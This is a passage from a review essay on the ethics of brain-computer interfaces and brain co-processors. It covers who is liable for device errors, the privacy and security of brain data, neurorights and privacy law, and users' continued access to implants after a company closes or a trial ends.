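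Many drivers can also stop driving and take the bus. A stroke patient who fails the test may lose the use of his hand. Rainey and colleagues deal with this by separating necessary from recreational use. Nina needs her brain-controlled wheelchair for everyday life, while Rick rides one for fun. If each accidentally runs into a bystander, Rick deserves more blame, because he had no need to take the risk. Nina's blame still depends on what happened:

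- If the chair malfunctioned, or she saw the bystander but couldn't correct its path in time, she seems blameless.
- If steering took up so much of her attention that she never saw the bystander, she may be responsible, and more training might help.
- If she failed to consider the chance of hitting someone, she is responsible, and engineers might add automatic avoidance to the chair.

This seems fairer to the stroke patient than a rule that places full responsibility on every trained user. It also resolves a puzzle that Rainey and colleagues raise. Poor control seems to make users less responsible, but users know in advance that their control is poor, so using the device at all could be reckless. They answer that someone who can't otherwise act has a good reason to accept the risk, and that other people should make reasonable adjustments, as employers do for disabled workers.

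Still, someone has to pay for the friend's treatment, even if the patient is less to blame. Licensing works for cars partly because drivers usually have to carry insurance, so an injured person can often be compensated even when the driver couldn't pay. Rao and Schönau adopt the idea of a license but not the insurance requirement. In Janet's story, her insurer refuses the other driver's claim, arguing that her condition voided the policy.

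A license would be an even poorer safeguard if the device affected judgment. Brown and colleagues describe a real case, a 62-year-old Dutch man who became manic about three years after receiving an open-loop stimulator for Parkinson's disease. Adjusting the device ended the mania, but without stimulation he was bedridden. His doctors let him decide about treatment only while the stimulator was off, and together they eventually chose to turn it back on and commit him to a psychiatric facility. He could well have passed a competence test soon after surgery. When a device can change its user's judgment, a court may have to ask who shaped the decision to act, as well as who produced the movement.

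### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent writers have written more about what kind of action or agent is involved than about who should be liable. Mehta wants research into how intending a movement differs in the brain from imagining it. This could eventually help with cases where a stray thought triggers the device, but it wouldn't settle who is liable for a change that an algorithm learned.

Tesink and colleagues ask whether a closed-loop device could be a moral agent, but leave the question of responsibility for future work. They cite *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability* (2016), by Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues, who thought a device could qualify if its decisions were so complex that even its designers couldn't predict them. But some philosophers who accept artificial moral agents treat blame as a separate question. On their view, the co-processor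 could do something wrong without being to blame for it, and the friend would still need a person or a company to compensate her.

Brain-to-brain interfaces complicate responsibility by involving more people. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (2025) asks whether people who make a decision through linked brains should bear responsibility collectively. One of its examples is a 2019 system that Rao helped to build. Collective responsibility might suit soldiers who agreed to decide together, but it is less obviously fair to someone the others outvoted.

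*Consent in flux* (2026) draws on Kögel and colleagues' interviews with nine BCI users, who tended to blame themselves when the device made an error. One recalled, "When there was a wrong command, I got cross with myself," and assumed that they hadn't concentrated properly. The stroke patient might likewise apologize to his friend for closing his hand too soon. A court that took the apology as evidence could blame him for a change in the algorithm that he never noticed.

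## What should protect users' privacy, security and continued access to their devices?

Anyone investigating the broken glass would want the co-processor's records, and so might an insurer, an employer or a thief. In *Brain Co-processors* (2023), Rao and Schönau warn that criminals, companies, spy agencies or the police could intercept wireless signals to or from a brain. Someone could also take over a poorly secured device and use its stimulation to make the user commit a crime or sign a will. If the device reached a memory area, an attacker might erase memories or write in false ones. They also mention viruses that impair thinking, and "brain spyware" that extracts, without users' permission, information about how they think and behave.

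In *Recommendations for Responsible Development and Application of Neurotechnologies*, Goering, Klein and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment, presented by Ivan Martinovic in 2012, in which a malicious application could extract confidential information through a BCI. They add that some headset companies had opened app stores where most applications got unrestricted access to users' raw brain recordings.

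In 2023, taking over someone's actions or memories was much more speculative, and it still is. Stimulation can set off fear or a memory in a patient, and Goering and colleagues describe animals that behaved as though they had seen an image when researchers had only stimulated their brains. These effects fall far short of planting a chosen memory in a person. To make someone sign a will, an attacker would have to know which stimulation pattern produces that act. Nobody knows the right pattern even for reaching toward a cup, and Rao's design starts from that problem.

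Cruder attacks would need much less knowledge. Someone who switched off a stimulator could bring back a patient's tremor, and someone who increased stimulation in the reward circuit might cause mania. The number of potential targets will grow as more people receive implants. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) describes a field moving from proof of concept toward early clinical use, with more trials of implanted BCIs and US clearance of one company's cortical interface in 2025.

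Rao and Schönau want engineers to consider security while designing a device. They also call for encryption with much stronger guarantees than current methods offer, and for laws that severely punish violations of a device's security or privacy. Severe penalties would probably deter a marketing company more than a foreign spy agency, so much of the protection depends on the engineering. Rao and Schönau think someone should find out what users want or need to share, and what they would rather keep private, before anyone writes the rules. A patient might be happy to send her tremor recordings to her neurologist but not want him to see a daily record of her mood.

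Gaudry, Ayaz and colleagues, including Rao, make a more specific proposal in *Projections and the Potential Societal Impact of the Future of Neurotechnologies* (2021). They recommend processing raw brain data quickly and then deleting it, because scientists may later learn to extract more from a recording than anyone expected when the user agreed to it, and because deletion prevents hackers from stealing it. The paper also recommends that any sharing require informed consent and cover only certain brain regions and time periods. It is mostly about future devices that need no surgery, and it credits Rao with work on the technology rather than with drafting the ethics sections. His co-authorship is good evidence that he was willing to endorse the proposal, but not that the idea was his.

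### Who should control brain data?

Goering and Klein worked out their proposals with a different set of co-authors, which did not include Rao. In May 2017, neuroscientists, engineers, ethicists and people from technology companies met at Columbia University for an NSF-sponsored workshop. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering, Agüera y Arcas et al., 2017), a commentary in *Nature* that Klein also co-authored, presented the group's first ideas. The 2021 recommendations developed these ideas at greater length.

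In their commentary, Yuste and colleagues started from the rule that companies should get no brain data unless the user explicitly opts in, after learning who will use the data, for what purpose and for how long. But they recognized that a company could still draw fairly good conclusions about people who refused by combining consenting users' brain data with internet searches and fitness records. They therefore wanted strict regulation of the sale and commercial use of brain data, perhaps modeled on the 1984 US law against selling organs. They also suggested federated learning, in which an algorithm trains on each person's own device and sends back only what it has learned, so the raw data stay there.

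By 2021 the group was more openly doubtful about consent. Goering and colleagues cite a study in which more than 80 percent of participants said they hadn't read, or hadn't really read, a software license agreement. Reading it might not help much, because nobody can yet predict what a company will be able to infer from brain data. An employee who understands the risks may still agree because she is afraid of losing her job.

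Their main proposals on consent and control are:

- Nobody may force people to give up brain data, or to have data or code written into their brains.
- Companies and researchers must obtain opt-in consent for each use, explain how to withdraw it, and return to the question over time.
- The law should prohibit some commercial uses even when the user consents, depending on what the data contain or could reveal.
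- Engineers should encrypt the data all the way from the recording site to the output device, send only the minimum needed at each stage, and log every time someone opens the data.

The ban on some uses regardless of consent ought to be the most controversial of these. It would stop a BCI user who needed money from selling her recordings, which is hard to reconcile with the group's concern for users' agency. The best defense is that the sale affects other people, since a company could use her data to draw conclusions about someone who refused to share theirs. However, that is also true of shopping records and social media posts. Goering and colleagues mention a study that predicted people's sexual orientation and political views from their Facebook likes. They think brain data deserve special treatment partly because companies haven't yet collected them on anything like the same scale, so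 there is still time to act.

Homomorphic encryption, one method the group recommends, lets a computer analyze data without decrypting them first, but it takes far more computing than ordinary analysis. That is a serious drawback for a closed-loop device that has to respond immediately. The group's other suggestion, processing the data on or near the recording device, seems more promising for implants.

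### Do users need new rights?

In 2017 Yuste and colleagues asked governments to add "neurorights" to international treaties. They expected this to be too weak by itself, because even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights isn't legally binding. So they also wanted a convention listing prohibited actions, with a United Nations group to check compliance. The 2021 paper gives mental liberty, mental privacy and mental integrity as examples of neurorights.

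Critics, including the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, object that human rights law already protects privacy, freedom of thought and the integrity of the person. Courts could apply those rights to brain devices without a new list of rights. A new list might do harm if governments took it to mean that the older rights had never covered the mind.

Goering and colleagues partly answer this by describing neurorights as a rethinking of existing rights. They also accept that brain devices are not a unique threat, since psychologists have planted false childhood memories using only words and pictures. This position is more modest than the word "neurorights" suggests, but it also weakens the case for a new treaty. If freedom of thought already rules out forced brain recording, a court or a United Nations body could confirm this without one.

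The gaps are easier to see in ordinary privacy law. Gaudry and colleagues point out that the main US health privacy law focuses on medical and research uses, so it may not cover a headset that someone buys to help concentrate. European law covers personal data more broadly, but its stricter consent rules for health data may not apply to brain recordings. Andrew (2025), in *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance*, a Geneva Academy working paper, also finds it unclear whether brain signals are medical information, biometric data or something new. A legislature can clarify this by amending a privacy law, which is quicker than negotiating a treaty.

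In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their consumer privacy laws protect. Colorado generally requires consent before a company processes such data, which is close to an opt-in rule, while California lets consumers limit how a company uses it. Chile had already gone further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology.

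These measures resemble parts of the 2017 and 2021 proposals, but the proposals may not have caused them, since many other people were asking for similar things. The connection is clearer in Andrew's working paper, which cites the 2021 recommendations, the paper that Rao signed with Gaudry, and Goering, Brown and Klein's article on relational agency. But its first citation of the recommendations supports only a general remark that neurotechnology could change ideas of identity, autonomy and privacy. Scholars have read the recommendations widely, and the Scopus database lists 138 citations of Goering and colleagues.

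### When the company closes or the trial ends

Users can also lose a device because its manufacturer stops supporting it. More than 350 blind people with retinal implants learned that the manufacturer, Second Sight, had stopped making and supporting them. Rao and Schönau use this case to argue that companies should design for a device's whole life, by using standard parts instead of custom ones wherever possible so that others can replace them, and by including ethicists on the design team from the beginning.

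They also want lawmakers to consider extending right-to-repair laws to brain devices. In some countries these laws already let people fix their own electronics or choose who does it. But usually only the manufacturer can repair an implant. Open sourcing the technology could help if the company releases its designs before it runs out of money. A regulator could require the company to deposit them with a third party before the first implant surgery.

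Last, they suggest shared industry standards, so that one company's parts work with another's. Pacemaker manufacturers adopted voluntary standards in the 1980s, which made replacing parts safer. One maker of cochlear implants has also promised that each new sound processor will work with all of its old implants. This promise is useful while the company exists, but would do little for patients if it closed.

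Some of these remedies conflict with the ones for privacy and security. Independent repairers need a way into the device, and a thief could use it too. Publishing the code need not make an attack easy if each implant has its own secret key, but someone trustworthy has to hold the key after the company has closed. Gaudry and colleagues recommend deleting recordings quickly, but they also want standards that promote or even require the sharing of raw or processed data, so that a replacement device doesn't have to learn about its user from scratch. Without those recordings, a co-processor user might face a long period of retraining. Keeping the trained settings and deleting the recordings could be a reasonable compromise.

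Trial participants can lose support even when the company is doing well. *Post-Trial Access to Device Maintenance*, a 2026 law review article, reports that people whose experimental implants have changed their lives almost always lose maintenance and care when the trial ends, and that sponsors typically have no long-term plan for the devices. Fleeting and colleagues explain that insurers can refuse to pay because an implant is still experimental, and that manufacturers may stop producing compatible parts or software. A flat battery could then bring back a severe illness or take away an ability that the implant had restored.

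Goering and Klein's group uses the philosopher Henry Richardson's idea of "moral entanglement" to argue that the intimacy between researchers and participants creates special duties of care, including a duty to provide continued access to a device that helps. Part of this intimacy is some loss of privacy, because participants give researchers access to their brains and so to information that would otherwise stay private. Participants also take risks without full compensation, form close relationships with the team and come to depend on it.

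The argument is that researchers and the agencies that fund them have these duties. It applies less obviously to a manufacturer that has had no contact with the patient, even though that manufacturer may be the only source of a compatible battery.

There is still no settled answer on who should do what. *What Happens After a Neural Implant Study*, by Dasgupta, Klein, Goering and colleagues, reports on an expert workshop and finds little consensus on how to run or end implant trials. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Continuing trial responsibilities for implantable neural devices* describes a paper in which neuroethics experts offer researchers points to consider. These may help a team planning a trial, but a patient whose implant has stopped working needs to know whom to call. Under the heading of responsibility, *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States* (2025) mentions post-trial duties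 in connection with only one of the policy documents it discusses.

Participants need support from other people as well as a working battery. In *The “Wheels That Keep Me Goin’”*, Brown, MacDuffie and colleagues, including Goering and Klein (2025), interviewed and surveyed six people in long-term implant trials, four with BCIs and two with DBS. They also spoke to five of the spouses, parents, paid caregivers and others who supported participants. Transport and physical care mattered, but so did company, emotional support and help with understanding what was going on. The researchers found that the participants and some of their supporters did substantial work to make the trials succeed. The sample is too small to show how common each kind of support is, but researchers can use the findings to see what a trial budget might leave out.

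Some BCI trials offer no medical benefit, so there may be no useful device for the participant to keep. *Recognizing Brain Pioneering as Hard Work* (Versalovic, Mamede and colleagues, 2026), which Goering and Klein co-wrote, draws on interviews with people in such trials. Many stayed for three to five years, sometimes with two or three training sessions a week. Several compared taking part to a job without being prompted. One complained of getting $50 for a several-hour visit while the project received millions, and another asked researchers not to "ghost" participants once the results were out.

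Versalovic and colleagues recommend paying participants more where possible, but in the US, earning too much can affect disability benefits. They therefore also suggest sending participants the results, inviting them to conferences and giving them a say in how the team shares data. Researchers usually assume that participants want to stay anonymous, but some want public credit for their work. Researchers should ask each participant, much as Rao and Schönau would ask users before writing privacy rules.

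But asking people one at a time gives them little bargaining power. Pham and colleagues propose long-term partnerships between ethicists and trial participants, partly so that participants can organize and press for what they need before, during and after a study. For example, a group of former participants could tell new volunteers to ask, before agreeing to surgery, who will replace the battery.
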